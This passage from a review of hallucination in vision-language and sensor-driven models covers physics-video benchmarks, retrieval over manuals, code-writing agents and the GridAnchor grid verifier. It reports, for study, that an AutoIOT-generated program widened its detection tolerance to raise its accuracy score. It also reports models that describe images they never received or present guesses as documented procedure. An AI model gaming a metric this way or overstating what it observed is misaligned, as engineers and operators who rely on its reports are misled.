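| Identity | A dog becomes a sheep while walking | 10 | 80% | 60% |
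| Motion and forces | A toy duck starts moving without a push | 49 | 27% | 39% |
| Physical constraints | A campfire burns underwater | 25 | 32% | 36% |
| Near miss | A ball rolls past dominoes, which stay upright | 22 | 32% | 23% |
| Missing consequence | A hammer hits glass without breaking it | 19 | 53% | 42% |

The percentages are paired scores. With *N* pairs, let *c*⁺ be 1 if the model judges the expected video correctly and 0 if not, and let *c*⁻ be the same for the unexpected one. The paired score is

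(100/*N*) × Σ *c*⁺*c*⁻,

so a pair counts only if both verdicts are correct. A model that calls every video valid and says that every event occurred gets half the videos right and scores 0. Flipping a coin for each video would score about 25%.

Overall, GPT-4o scored 30.95% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 32.74%, not much better than the coin. Both models are old (GPT-4o came out in May 2024), so these figures are weak evidence about today's best models. The eight open models scored between 1.79% and 22.02%. They could do worse than a coin because they tended to give the same answer for both videos in a pair. InternVL2.5-8B, for example, judged 98.81% of the expected videos correctly but only 13.10% of the unexpected ones.

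In the domino scene, when the dominoes fell without the ball touching them, GPT-4o wrongly attributed the fall to kinetic energy transferred from the ball. When the ball missed and the dominoes stayed up, it still reported that they fell.

### Two pilots and a remedy

A lack of physics knowledge does not seem to cause these mistakes. In a pilot, Zhao and colleagues trained the open model VideoLLaMA3 further on physics questions and answers, and it then used correct physical concepts to give a more elaborate account of a collision that had never happened. In another pilot, they showed the model a single frame and asked where the ball was in relation to the dominoes, and it correctly reported the gap.

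The second pilot suggests that the model could detect the gap all along, although the paper illustrates both pilots with the domino scene and gives no rates. The single-frame question was also easier, because someone had already picked the frame that mattered and because a question about position evokes the usual story of balls and dominoes less strongly than a question about what happened.

The proposed remedy, PhyAR, trains a model to write its answer in a fixed order. The model first writes an observation, which covers only visible facts such as positions, contacts and the order of events, then an attribution, which explains those facts physically, and finally a verdict. The observation is therefore already part of the model's input when it produces the verdict. In one training video, a ceramic mug turns under a strong lamp without casting a shadow. The observation is that the wall is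 bare, the attribution is that ceramic is opaque and should block the light, and the verdict is that the video is physically invalid.

PhyAR also trains the model on both videos of a pair in the same parameter update. The two scenes are nearly identical, so the model cannot get both right by learning what usually happens in such scenes. Training left the vision encoder unchanged and took about three hours for one model and six for the other on four GPUs.

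VideoLLaMA3-7B's paired score rose from 13.69% to 41.67%, and InternVL2.5-8B's from 13.10% to 45.83%. About half of InternVL2.5's gain came from ordinary training on the verdicts alone, which brought it to 29.17%. Adding only the written observation and attribution raised the score to 36.31%, and adding only the pairing raised it to 34.52%. When Zhao and colleagues kept the written steps but paired each video with a random counterpart from the same category, the score was 42.86%. Pairing each video with its exact match therefore added about 3 points, or five of the 168 test pairs.

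Both trained models still fail on more than half of the pairs. They also became less accurate on ordinary videos, the expected member of each pair, with InternVL2.5 falling from 98.81% to 92.26% and VideoLLaMA3 from 97.62% to 84.52%. For an operator whose inlet works normally nearly every day, the training might do more harm than good.

The results on IntPhys2, a separate test with equal numbers of possible and impossible synthetic videos, are more worrying. Before training, InternVL2.5 called almost everything possible, so it correctly classified 93.48% of the possible videos but only 6.92% of the impossible ones. After training, the figures were 45.45% and 56.72%. This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that the reduction in bias carries over to new material. But although the models stopped favouring one answer, they did not learn to tell the two kinds of video apart. InternVL2.5's overall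 accuracy rose only from 50.20% to 51.09%, and VideoLLaMA3's from 49.01% to 52.27%, on a test where guessing gives 50%.

### Taking the picture away

A simpler way to test how much a model depends on an image is to damage or remove it. Lan and colleagues did this with POPE, a widely used test of whether a model claims to see objects that are absent. Deleting three quarters of the image tokens at random lowered accuracy by only about 3% for two of the models. Without any image, accuracy fell nearly to chance, so the models did use the picture but needed surprisingly little of it.

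Lan and colleagues then altered only the object in question. When they blacked out its exact outline, Qwen3-VL-8B still said the object was there in 94% of cases, down from 99%. A glove-shaped hole on a baseball player's hand is some evidence of a glove, so this answer is somewhat reasonable. The errors are harder to excuse in the cases where they replaced the object with an unrelated one. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of those cases, although the correct rate was zero.

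Some models also describe images they were never given. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that leading models readily produced detailed descriptions of this kind, including medical findings, and scored strikingly well on general and medical benchmarks without any images. Their scores dropped markedly when they were told to guess without an image rather than left to assume there was one. Much of a high score on a visual benchmark may therefore come from the wording of its questions.

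*Mirage Probes* (2026) labels individual replies by comparing the model's answers with and without the image. The label is a useful screen but not proof, and the paper calls it a proxy. If a model expects water to flow from an open valve and the video shows water flowing, the two answers will agree even if the model examined the video carefully. The comparison is most informative when the image contradicts the model's expectation, which is the reason for building pairs.

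### Quantities that change and quantities that do not

Many judgements about an industrial plant are about whether a quantity has changed. If an operator empties a wide tank into a narrow one, the water level is higher but the amount of water is the same. Psychologists call the understanding of this fact "conservation", and have long used it to study how children think.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 112 models the same kind of test in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*. In 192 videos, the amount stays the same while the appearance changes, for instance when someone pours liquid into a different glass or spreads out a row of coins. In 192 matched videos, the amount changes. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would score 33.3% on average. The models averaged between about 20% and 69%, while six human participants averaged 98.35%.

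Models that did well when the amount stayed the same tended to do badly when it changed. Of the 112 models, 82 got fewer than 10% of the pairs right, below the 11% expected from random guessing. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got more than a third right, and all three now have successors.

Luo and colleagues traced part of the problem to the wording of the questions. When they replaced every frame with a blank white image for 62 of the models, those models answered that the amount was the same in roughly 70% to 86% of cases. With the real videos, models were right in only about 60% of the cases where the amount had stayed the same. A prior towards "the same" cannot explain this drop, because the prior was correct in those cases, so the models must also have misread the videos.

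A model can also choose the right answer while describing impossible physics. In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) had seven models write down the initial state of a scene, the change they predicted, the resulting state and the answer. A program then checked whether these statements could all be true together. A model fails if, for example, it writes that the net force on a cart points right and that the cart accelerates to the left.

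Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 76% of its answers correct, but 18% of those correct answers came with an invalid account. The share was 42% for the weakest model. Bourigault does not assume that the written account shows how the model reached its answer. The account still matters because a person or a control program may act on any part of it.

The same study includes a test meant to separate misreading a scene from mispredicting what happens next. Giving GPT-4o the correct initial state raised its accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and adding the correct change raised it by another 19, so its main difficulty was prediction. For Claude Opus 4.7, the correct state lowered accuracy by 9 points and the correct change lowered it by a further 13. The method therefore does not work well for the strongest models. Bourigault suspects that the supplied descriptions disrupted Claude's own way of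 reading the scene.

### Weak perception or a strong prior?

The false reports might instead come from weak perception. A model that cannot detect the gap between the ball and the dominoes has only its prior to rely on, so it would make the same errors.

Some of Zhao and colleagues' own results fit this reply. Before training, InternVL2.5 described the decisive anomaly in only 9 of the 127 impossible test videos. It still called six of those nine valid, an error that is hard to attribute to perception. In the 41 videos where an expected event failed to occur, it described the facts correctly 15 times and gave the wrong verdict after only one of these descriptions. Most of the errors were therefore already present in the description. This does not settle the matter, since a model may misdescribe a scene either because it missed something or because its prior shaped the wording.

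Tests on a video encoder give the reply more support. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal representations of the encoder V-JEPA2-G distinguished possible from impossible events in IntPhys2 about 58% of the time, barely better than chance, although they identified differences in appearance about 98% of the time. If the encoders in language models retain equally little information about whether events are possible, training the language part cannot recover it, which might explain why PhyAR stayed near 50% on the same test. But PhyAR used a different encoder, and a larger network could extract information that a simple classifier misses.

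However, PhyAR improved greatly on PriorPair with an unchanged encoder, so the encoder must have been supplying useful evidence that the models had not used. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) gives similar evidence for five models. Even when a model answered all the preliminary questions about the visual evidence correctly, it got the final answer wrong more often if the wording strongly favoured a different one. Rewording the text to weaken that expectation could change the final answer without changing the visual judgements.

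A vision-language model shown a peacock with three legs often answers that it has two. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of putting worked examples in the prompt, such as a dog with five legs and the answer "5", without changing the model. These examples should help little if the model cannot count legs in a picture. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 percentage points on pictures that contradict what it learned to expect in training, and 2.9 points on ordinary pictures. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on the contradictory pictures and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones.

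This is good evidence that a prior was suppressing an ability the models already had. But gains were smaller and less selective in small models, and in counting, the hardest task, the two large models lost 6 to 7 points on ordinary animals. The examples also mixed normal and abnormal pictures, which suggests that abnormal ones are common in this setting. In Barua and colleagues' formula, that would lower the prior enough for the same visual evidence to outweigh it, provided there was some evidence to begin with.

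Barua and colleagues' experiments suggest that neither weak perception nor a strong prior is probably a complete explanation. Blurring the image steadily reduced its influence on the answer, as the weak-perception account implies, but a model's starting preference also affected the answer. For PriorPair, a strong prior seems to better explain the near misses, where a still frame was enough to recover the gap. For IntPhys2 and conservation, the evidence favours weak perception.

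### What newer models do

Some models rely too much on their priors, while others rely too much on the video. Tong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Perception Collides with Priors*, made 984 videos that begin and end normally but have an impossible event in the middle, such as a banana turning into a phone. They asked models to say what each video showed and, separately, to ignore the video and say what common sense would predict. InternVL3.5 answered 28.8% of the video questions correctly and 61.3% of the common-sense questions. LLaVA-Video had the opposite problem, scoring 72.6% on the video questions and 27.7% on the common-sense ones, because it kept describing the video even when told to ignore it.

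Popular methods for reducing hallucination mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Visual contrastive decoding, which favours words that become less likely when the image is distorted, raised InternVL3.5's score on the video questions to 63.2% but cut its common-sense score to 33.8%. The best model overall, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 87.7% and 81.8%, so a model can do well on both. Tong and colleagues report near-perfect scores when captions replaced the videos, and take this to mean that the conflict arises only between pictures and words. But the captions may have made the questions too easy, because they came from the same scripts as the correct options.

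Models from the second half of 2026 appear to recognize what a video shows but still give answers it does not support. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,721 questions about everyday recordings. GPT-6.1 Terra was right on 97.7% of the questions that could be answered from the video. It declined 47.9% of those that could not, but only 5.2% when the researchers withheld the video. Where the video gave only clues, the model reached a plausible answer 85.5% of the time but presented it as a guess just 3.3% of the time. When the prompt explicitly allowed guesses and refusals, it guessed appropriately on 49.8% of the clue-only questions and declined 78.0% of the unanswerable ones.

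*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested the newest models on a harder task, predicting a chain reaction from a drawing. Each drawing has a twin with one small difference, such as a slightly wider counterweight on a seesaw, that determines whether a moving object hits a particular person. GPT-6-Astra had 75% accuracy on whether the person is hit, compared with 50% for random guessing, and predicted the complete outcome of both drawings in 39% of pairs. On a smaller set, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69% and 24%.

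Misreading the drawings explains few of these errors. When Ferrara replaced the drawing with exact coordinates, three Claude 5.5 models improved only from 57–59% to 60–64%. When he kept the drawing and wrote out the deciding calculation, including speeds that no still image can show, they reached 82–91%. Because the drawings do not show the outcome, these errors are failures to predict rather than failures to report an observation. But the four Claude models that answered the full set gave both twins the same answer in 50–69% of pairs, much as the older models did with PriorPair. Zhao and colleagues did not test any of these newer models, so it is still unknown how well the newer models would handle the ball that misses the dominoes.

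An operator needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. For the blocked inlet, the operator could show the model one frame and ask only whether water is leaving the pipe. If the model answers correctly, it can interpret the image well enough, and a narrower question or a few examples of dry pipes in the prompt may fix the reports. If it still reports water, the operator needs a closer camera or a flow meter.

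## Supplying evidence through sensor data, documents and tools

A sensor reading, such as one from a flow meter, helps a language model only if it reaches the model in a usable form. Developers mostly supply evidence by writing readings into the prompt, adding the results of a document search, or letting the model write and run a program on the data.

| Method | Input | Steps | Output | Where it can fail |
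|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings in the prompt | Sensor values | Select and thin out the values, add units and times, write them as text | A statement about the system | Lost samples, misread numbers, missing units, old values |
| Retrieval | A question and a set of documents | Index the documents, search them, insert the best passages | An answer with a citation | Wrong passage, or right passage wrongly applied |
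| Programs | A question and the full data | Write code, run it, report the result | A computed value and the code behind it | Wrong calculation, or wrong conclusion from a correct value |

Sensor data, documents and tools can supply facts that a model lacks, which removes one cause of hallucination. The survey *When IoT Meet LLMs* (Kök, Demirci and Özdemir, 2024) calls sensors the "sensing body parts" of a language model and expects their data to reduce hallucination. It cites IoT-LLM, a system by An and colleagues that combines preprocessed readings, retrieved background knowledge and step-by-step prompts. IoT-LLM improved the performance of existing models on five sensor tasks by 65%, but an overall score doesn't show which errors remained. For example, a model given the level of a tank may still have the manual for the wrong pump. It may misread the level, or repeat what an operator said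 instead of using the gauge reading. It may also report a leak when someone has opened a tap.

### Readings in the prompt

A long series of sensor readings can exceed the memory of the computer running the model. In the tests for *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), text-only models first received the full series. When memory ran out, they received only every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth reading. Suppose a sensor records pressure once a second and a spike lasts five seconds. If the software keeps every sixteenth reading, the chance that it keeps one from the spike is 5/16, or about 31%. If it keeps none, the model will report a steady pressure, and nothing in its prompt will show the error. Adding the highest and lowest values for each interval would prevent this particular error and use little extra memory.

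A program called the tokenizer then splits the text, including the remaining numbers, into tokens. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, gives the well-known example of models ranking 9.11 above 9.9. Tokenizers often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11" and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", and 11 is larger than 9.

Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. If a tokenizer groups digits from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, but 234567 becomes 234 and 567, so the same digits end up in different groups. Singh and Strouse found that models do arithmetic more accurately when digits are grouped from the right, as people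 do with commas, than from the left.

Developers can also rescale sensor readings before giving them to the model. *Towards Interpretable Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) rescaled every value to a whole number from 00 to 99 and gave each digit its own token. For a tank 3 m deep, each step on that scale is about 3 cm, which limits how tight a tolerance users can ask for. The model also can't state the level in metres unless the prompt explains the scale.

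*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) suggests that tokenization partly explains why models follow users' statements over conflicting sensor data. A value such as a mean acceleration of 0.2801 may lose its numerical meaning when the tokenizer splits it, whereas an operator's remark that the machine is standing still is already in ordinary language. This explanation is plausible but not established.

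More sensor readings do not always help. The numeracy review cites tests by Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) in which adding irrelevant numbers to maths problems reduced some models' performance by up to 65%. Newer models probably lose less, but it still seems unwise to put readings from every sensor in a plant into one prompt. *TimeSRL* (2026) warns that models given long, mixed streams of numbers can produce plausible explanations with little basis in the data.

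The unit of a sensor reading matters as much as its digits. If a level of 2.1 m is given only as "2.1", a model could take it as feet, which would be 0.64 m, and start a pump that should run only below 1.5 m. The prompt should give the quantity, unit, sensor and time for each reading.

The time matters because a correct reading can be out of date when the model uses it. *ChurnBench* (2026) tests for old values in caches (stored copies of data), precomputed totals and search indexes. It compares each answer with the value that was correct when the system retrieved its data, which separates stale data from faulty reasoning. In systems that refresh on a schedule, it found no sign that answers became more outdated as a cache aged, contrary to the original hypothesis. Staleness depended on how long the system kept a value before refreshing it, multiplied by how often the underlying value changed.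 If a tank fills by 1 cm a minute and the software refreshes its copy every ten minutes, the level in the prompt may be up to 10 cm too low, whether the cache is a day old or a year old.

Agents can also keep using a reading long after they received it. *ChronoState* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents ignored the real time between turns, so they relied on old context or repeated tool calls unnecessarily. Its method supplies the elapsed time through a hidden numerical input rather than the visible prompt. A plant could more simply use ordinary software to discard expired readings before the model receives them.

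### Retrieving manuals and past incidents

A pump's manual may contain repair instructions that an operator can't get from a gauge reading. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to give a model such documents. Software first splits the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When someone asks a question, the software computes the question's embedding, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and inserts them into the prompt. The model then writes an answer, ideally citing each passage it used.

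Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, tested this on the manuals of a naval system built by the shipbuilder Fincantieri. The system has over 100 manuals, each with hundreds of procedures, and many procedures share the same symptoms. They chose 25 problems and worded each in four ways, with either the manual's terms or vaguer synonyms, and with or without the name of the right document.

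The search returned four passages per question. They included the correct passage 41% of the time when the question used the manual's terms, but only 19% of the time when it used synonyms. For five of the 25 problems, the search never found the correct passage, even with the manual's terms. The researchers also read the answers from their best model, a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They then deleted the correct procedure from the collection, left the symptoms in place and asked again.

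| Wording of the question | All steps given | Some steps given | Wrong | Wrong after the procedure was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual's terms, document named | 64% | 28% | 8% | 52% |
| Synonyms, document named | 48% | 16% | 36% | 52% |
| Manual's terms, document not named | 44% | 20% | 36% | 68% |
| Synonyms, document not named | 24% | 20% | 56% | 72% |

Without documents, 60% of the answers to the best-worded questions were wrong, compared with 8% when the collection was complete. The difference directly measures how many errors the missing facts caused, although each percentage is based on only 25 questions. Much of the benefit disappeared when operators used their own words, as they probably would in an emergency.

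Rossi and colleagues used small models that a company could run itself, because the manuals were confidential. *Large Language Model hallucination mitigation in three industrial use cases* (2026) also describes a move from online to offline models. A larger model would probably read the retrieved passages better, but it would not help when the search missed a relevant passage.

After the deletion, the model still gave every step of the correct procedure for 36% of the best-worded questions, often by adapting the procedure for a similar component. Rossi and colleagues consider this useful in an emergency if an expert checks the result. But by the support test, such an answer is a hallucination if the model presents it as the documented procedure, and citing the manual for a different pump would make it more misleading. The researchers sensibly recommend that systems distinguish what they retrieved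 from what they inferred.

Better search can prevent many of these errors. *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a Bosch production line where technicians ask questions such as why a station keeps producing faulty welds after they have replaced the electrodes. A keyword search tends to return advice about electrodes, which the technician has already replaced. The new system uses a language model to extract fields from the question, such as the station, symptom, component and error code, then compares them with the same fields in each past maintenance record. Codes have to match exactly, while descriptions only need similar meanings. Experts set the weights of the fields at 0.40 for the symptom, 0.15 each for the component and error code, and 0.10 each for the station, process and production line.

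A record could still rank highly because of one shared field. The software therefore multiplies each score by

1 / (1 + 1/*m* − 1/*n*),

where the record has *n* fields and the question mentions *m* of them. For a record with six fields, the factor is 0.55 if the question mentions one of them and 0.86 if it mentions three. Two other ranking methods then help reorder the best matches, and the model writes an answer with links to its sources.

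The system ranked the right record first on 25 of 26 test questions, compared with 16 for an ordinary RAG system. On the 23 questions that experts rated for both systems, its answers received 84.1% of the maximum rating, compared with 44.9% for the ordinary system. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the success to matching individual fields. But the final reordering was at least as important, because without it the system ranked the right record first only 18 times.

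Over eight months on the production line, the system gave 10,664 answers. Users flagged 529 of them, and experts confirmed that 400 were wrong, an error rate of 3.75%. The true rate is at least that high, because nobody checked the unflagged answers. It is probably much higher, since answers in the controlled test fell about 16% short of full marks, and a technician who follows plausible but wrong advice may never find out that it was wrong.

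### The right procedure and the wrong step

Models still make errors even when they don't need to search for the relevant procedure. In *DiagFlowBench*, Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) put the complete procedure into the prompt. They turned 50 industrial troubleshooting flowcharts into 1,676 conversations and tested ten models as maintenance advisers. In half of the conversations, the operator reported only things the flowchart covered. In the other half, the operator sometimes raised something outside the flowchart, such as an undocumented fault, and the model was supposed to abstain, ask for clarification or refer the operator to someone else.

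The models chose the correct next step 70.1% to 85.0% of the time when the flowchart covered the operator's report. When it didn't, they invented a step in only 2.2% to 8.6% of cases, but in 15.7% to 67.4% they recommended a real step from the flowchart that the report gave no reason to take. Gil de Avalle and colleagues call this second error forced mapping. For example, a conveyor flowchart might ask whether the belt runs straight, and the operator might reply that there is a smell of burning. If the model answers "tighten the left roller", which is a step in the flowchart, a program that only checks whether the step exists would accept the answer.

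The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, still failed to abstain in 18.7% of the cases where it should have. The prompt told every model to abstain if nothing in the procedure matched, but that was one instruction among several, as it would be in practice. Newer models may do better. Counting invented steps is not enough to measure success, since GPT-OSS 120B invented steps least often (2.2%) but recommended an inapplicable step in 43.1% of cases.

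Models can also add details that are missing from the source document to an otherwise faithful answer. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that these may be dates, figures or causal links, and that the wording does not distinguish them from supported details. If a manual lists bearing wear as one cause of vibration and the log records vibration, together they support "the bearing may be worn" but not "the worn bearing caused the shutdown", even if the answer cites both correctly.

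### Computing the answer with a program

To answer a question about a quantity, the model can write a program instead of reading thousands of numbers itself. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) uses three set-ups, which give the model the raw series, access to it through Python code, or both. With code alone, the program reads the full data from a file and only its output enters the prompt. This avoids down-sampling the data or tokenizing every reading.

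Shen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoIOT*, developed a system that writes complete programs for sensor data. A user describes a task in ordinary language, such as finding the heartbeats in a set of electrocardiograms, and says where the data are. The system, which used GPT-4, then works through these steps:

1. It searches the web for the relevant terms and methods.
2. It writes an outline of an algorithm and expands it into a detailed design.
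3. It writes code for each part and joins the parts into one program.
4. It runs the program and uses any error messages to correct it.
5. It looks for better methods and repeats the process, producing five versions in all, and keeps the one that performs best.

The main safety argument for having a model write a program to analyse sensor data is that an engineer can inspect the program. If a model reads an electrocardiogram directly and reports 72 beats per minute, the engineer can only accept the number or measure it again. With a program, the engineer can see which filter, threshold and rule produced the number. If the program applies the same fixed rule to every recording, one careful review covers all of them. Invention is also easier to notice in code. An invented heart rate looks like any other, but a program fails if it imports a software package that does not exist, as early attempts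 by GPT-4 did.

The results were mixed. For heartbeat detection, the generated program was more accurate than two of the five conventional algorithms, Pan-Tompkins and Engzee. For recognising activities such as walking from motion sensors, the generated programs did better than two simple neural networks and worse than three more sophisticated ones. Processing the heartbeat data took 25 minutes and used 8 MB of network traffic. When the researchers instead sent the readings to a language model, as in Penetrative AI, the task took much longer and used more than 50 MB. But Shen and colleagues do not compare the accuracy of the two approaches, so the claim that programs are safer rests on the argument that people can inspect them, not on a measured fall in hallucinations.

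One of their findings shows why someone has to inspect the programs. The researchers counted a heartbeat as correctly detected if it fell within a certain distance of the true position. When they told the system to improve accuracy, the new program used a wider tolerance, so more detections counted as correct, but false positives also increased. An engineer could see this change by reading the code, but not from the higher accuracy alone. Inspection is less useful for the activity-recognition programs, because these train neural networks whose decisions depend on large sets of numbers that people can't interpret as rules.

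Exact calculation also does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. *TimeThink* (2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter model that could run Python with a model trained specifically to interpret series of measurements. On the simplest artificial questions, the model with Python scored 83.7 and the specialised model 72.8, as expected given that short programs had defined the correct answers. On real-world data from SenTSR-Bench, the model with Python scored only 25.8, while the specialised model scored 35.5. The models differ in more than their access to Python, so these results do not isolate its effect. Still, a program can show that a motor's vibration doubled at 3 a.m. without showing whether a worn bearing or a heavier load caused it.

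### Deciding whether to look for more evidence

When the evidence is insufficient, the model can sometimes ask for more. Suppose a water tank's gauge reads 2.1 m, but the level calculated from the pump log is 1.4 m. If the pump has to start when the level falls below 1.5 m, the two figures call for different actions, and the model should ask someone to measure the tank by hand. But if the question is whether the tank holds at least 1 m for firefighting, both figures give the same answer and the measurement is unnecessary.

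Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *New Evidence, Same Choice*, tested whether vision-language models can make this distinction. In one type of problem, a block receives a known push and the model must say whether it will slide past a mark. The distance is

*d* = *J*² / (2*μgm*²),

where *J* is the strength of the push (its impulse), *μ* is the friction coefficient, *g* is gravity and *m* is the block's mass. The prompt gives two possible masses and two possible values of friction, and an image shows the result of one earlier experiment, such as how far the block coasted. The model can answer at once or choose another experiment. Measuring either property costs one unit and measuring both costs two. A free-fall test also costs one unit, but reveals neither property.

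For example, an object with a mass of 1 or 2 kg might receive a push of 2 N s on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.1 or 0.3. The image reveals the friction but not the mass.

| Friction shown by the image | Distance at 1 kg | Distance at 2 kg | Will it pass 0.34 m? | Will it pass 1.36 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.04 m | 0.51 m | Yes, so answer now | Measure the mass |
| 0.3 | 0.68 m | 0.17 m | Measure the mass | No, so answer now |

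The correct decision is to answer if every remaining possibility gives the same result, and otherwise to choose the cheapest experiment that is certain to settle the question. Replacing the image but keeping the question always changes the correct decision, so Saha and colleagues could score the two decisions as a pair, like the videos in PriorPair.

They created 288 such pairs from problems about sliding blocks, bouncing objects and springs, and gave them to six open models. When the models had to reply immediately, they made the same choice for both images in 95.1% to 100% of pairs, and no model got both right in more than 0.3% of pairs. When the models could first write up to two sentences of reasoning, they changed their choice more often. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, then got both right in 5.9% of pairs. Random guessing among the five options would get both right in 4% of pairs, and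 the difference is within the margin of error.

In the immediate replies, when the 3B version of Qwen needed more evidence and chose to measure a single property, it repeated a measurement it already had 83.5% of the time. The 32B version rarely did this, but it stopped too early in 75.7% of the cases that needed another measurement.

Saha and colleagues also tested reading and calculation separately. Qwen 7B read the ruler in the image to within 5% in 83.7% of cases, while the other models did so in 2.8% to 48.3%. But when the models had to use the image to choose between two possible values of a property, all six scored between 49.7% and 53.5%, about the same as guessing. When the prompt supplied every property as a number, leaving only the calculation, no model answered more than 50.4% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Format caused some of these failures. Pixtral scored 0.1% on the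 calculations because it nearly always ran out of space before giving an answer, and 45.5% when it had room for brief reasoning.

The 5.9% figure reflects the models' poor reading and calculation as well as their choice of experiments. Replacing each model's choice with the correct one shows more clearly how much the choice itself contributed. For Qwen 3B, this raised the share of questions answered correctly with sufficient evidence from 18.8% to 31.7%, and cut the average cost from 0.99 to 0.50 units. Taking both measurements every time achieved 32.1%, at a cost of 2 units.

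In a plant with a known list of possible faults, ordinary software could use the same rule to choose the next measurement. That would prevent unnecessary tests, but a model as weak as Qwen 3B would still misinterpret most of the results. The six models date from 2024 and 2025 and have at most 32 billion parameters, so today's leading models may do much better.

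## Checking claims against measurements and physical laws

A program can catch some misread or invented values without knowing the right answer, because claims about one physical system constrain each other. Suppose a water tank with a floor area of 10 m² stood at 1.9 m an hour ago. Since then, the inlet meter has recorded 3 m³ of water coming in and the pump log 1 m³ going out, so the level should now be

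1.9 + (3 − 1)/10 = 2.1 m.

A residual is the difference between a claimed value and the value that measurements or a physical model imply. If a language model reports 1.4 m and the implied value is 2.1 m, the residual is −0.7 m. A verifier, a separate program or model that checks a claim before anyone relies on it, can reject this one because ordinary meter errors do not add up to 70 cm.

A large residual shows only that at least one of the figures is wrong. The model may have misreported the level, but the inlet meter may also have failed, or the tank may have a leak. The relation between depth and pressure can help narrow this down. Water 2.1 m deep exerts about 20.6 kPa on the tank floor, and water 1.4 m deep exerts about 13.7 kPa, so a pressure sensor at the bottom would show which level to believe. Other false claims, such as an invented temperature for a tank with no thermometer, leave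 no residual.

### Three agents on a power grid

GridAnchor, the verifier that Bahi and Masrur built for power grids, applies this principle to hundreds of claims at a time. They tested it on a simulated rural network with 97 buses, the points where loads and generators connect. Engineers state voltages relative to the nominal value, so 1.05 means 5% above nominal, and every bus has to stay between 0.95 and 1.05. Without control, at least one bus leaves this band in 31% of a year's quarter-hour steps, mainly because of wind farms.

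Three agents run the network in sequence. A forecaster predicts the load and available renewable power at every bus. A state estimator uses the forecast and meter readings to estimate the voltage at every bus, although only 16 buses have a voltage meter. A dispatcher uses both agents' messages to set how fast the batteries charge and how much wind and solar power to curtail (hold back) in each of six zones. It also reports its prediction of the highest voltage and the total power it is curtailing.

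The first two agents are small neural networks that output numbers. The dispatcher is technically a language model, but it has only 0.83 million parameters and a vocabulary of 31 symbols, and Bahi and Masrur trained it from scratch to imitate a conventional controller. A general-purpose model could fail in quite different ways, so the experiments are better evidence about the checking method than about how often such a model would hallucinate on a real grid.

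To get enough errors to study, Bahi and Masrur corrupted the agents' messages on purpose. Their eight types of hallucination include these:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Confabulated value | An ordinary-looking load from some other time replaces the correct one |
| Unit or scale slip | 300 kW becomes 300 MW |
| Sign inversion | A battery that should charge discharges |
| Stale replay | The agent repeats its message from an hour or a day ago |
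| Entity swap | Two buses exchange their voltages |
| Subtle drift | The claims for one zone move slowly away from the truth |
| Unfaithful rationale | The dispatcher states a curtailment that its own settings do not produce |

### Residuals from meters and circuit laws

The simplest residual on the grid is the same as on the tank, with power in place of water. Whatever the buses consume beyond what they generate has to arrive through the substation, so the residual is

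measured substation power − (claimed load − claimed generation + losses).

If the agents claim a load of 8 MW and generation of 5 MW, and the losses are 0.1 MW, the substation meter should read 3.1 MW. Comparing the claims with the meter would easily expose a mix-up of kilowatts and megawatts at one bus, but it can miss smaller hallucinations. The network has 96 loads with a combined peak of 10.6 MW, an average of about 110 kW. A load claim counts as a hallucination when it is off by 10% of the rating, or roughly 11 kW for a typical bus. The substation meter's 0.5% error is about 16 kW at 3.1 MW, which is enough to hide an error of that size.

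Voltages give a more local check. GridAnchor uses a linear approximation of the laws of the circuit,

**v** ≈ **v**<sub>ref</sub> + *S<sub>p</sub>*(**p** − **p**<sub>ref</sub>) + *S<sub>q</sub>*(**q** − **q**<sub>ref</sub>),

where **v** lists the voltages at all buses, and **p** and **q** list the active and reactive power fed in at each one. (Reactive power flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing work, but it affects the voltage.) The matrices *S<sub>p</sub>* and *S<sub>q</sub>* give the change in each voltage per unit of power. Bahi and Masrur computed them once, by changing each input slightly in a full simulation.

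Suppose that 1 MW of extra wind power raises the voltage at a certain bus by 0.004, and that the forecaster predicts 5 MW more than in the reference case, where the voltage was 1.00. The forecast then implies a voltage of 1.02. If the estimator gives 0.98 but a meter at the bus reads 1.02, the estimator is probably wrong, because the meter matches the forecast. At a bus without a meter, the verifier can detect that the two agents disagree but has no measurement to show which one is wrong.

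GridAnchor also compares each claim with the last one it accepted, the largest output seen at that time of year, and the usual pattern across buses. To check the dispatcher, it runs the proposed action through the linear model and compares the resulting voltage with the dispatcher's prediction. A small neural network then combines all the residuals into one suspicion score per claim.

### From scores to alarms

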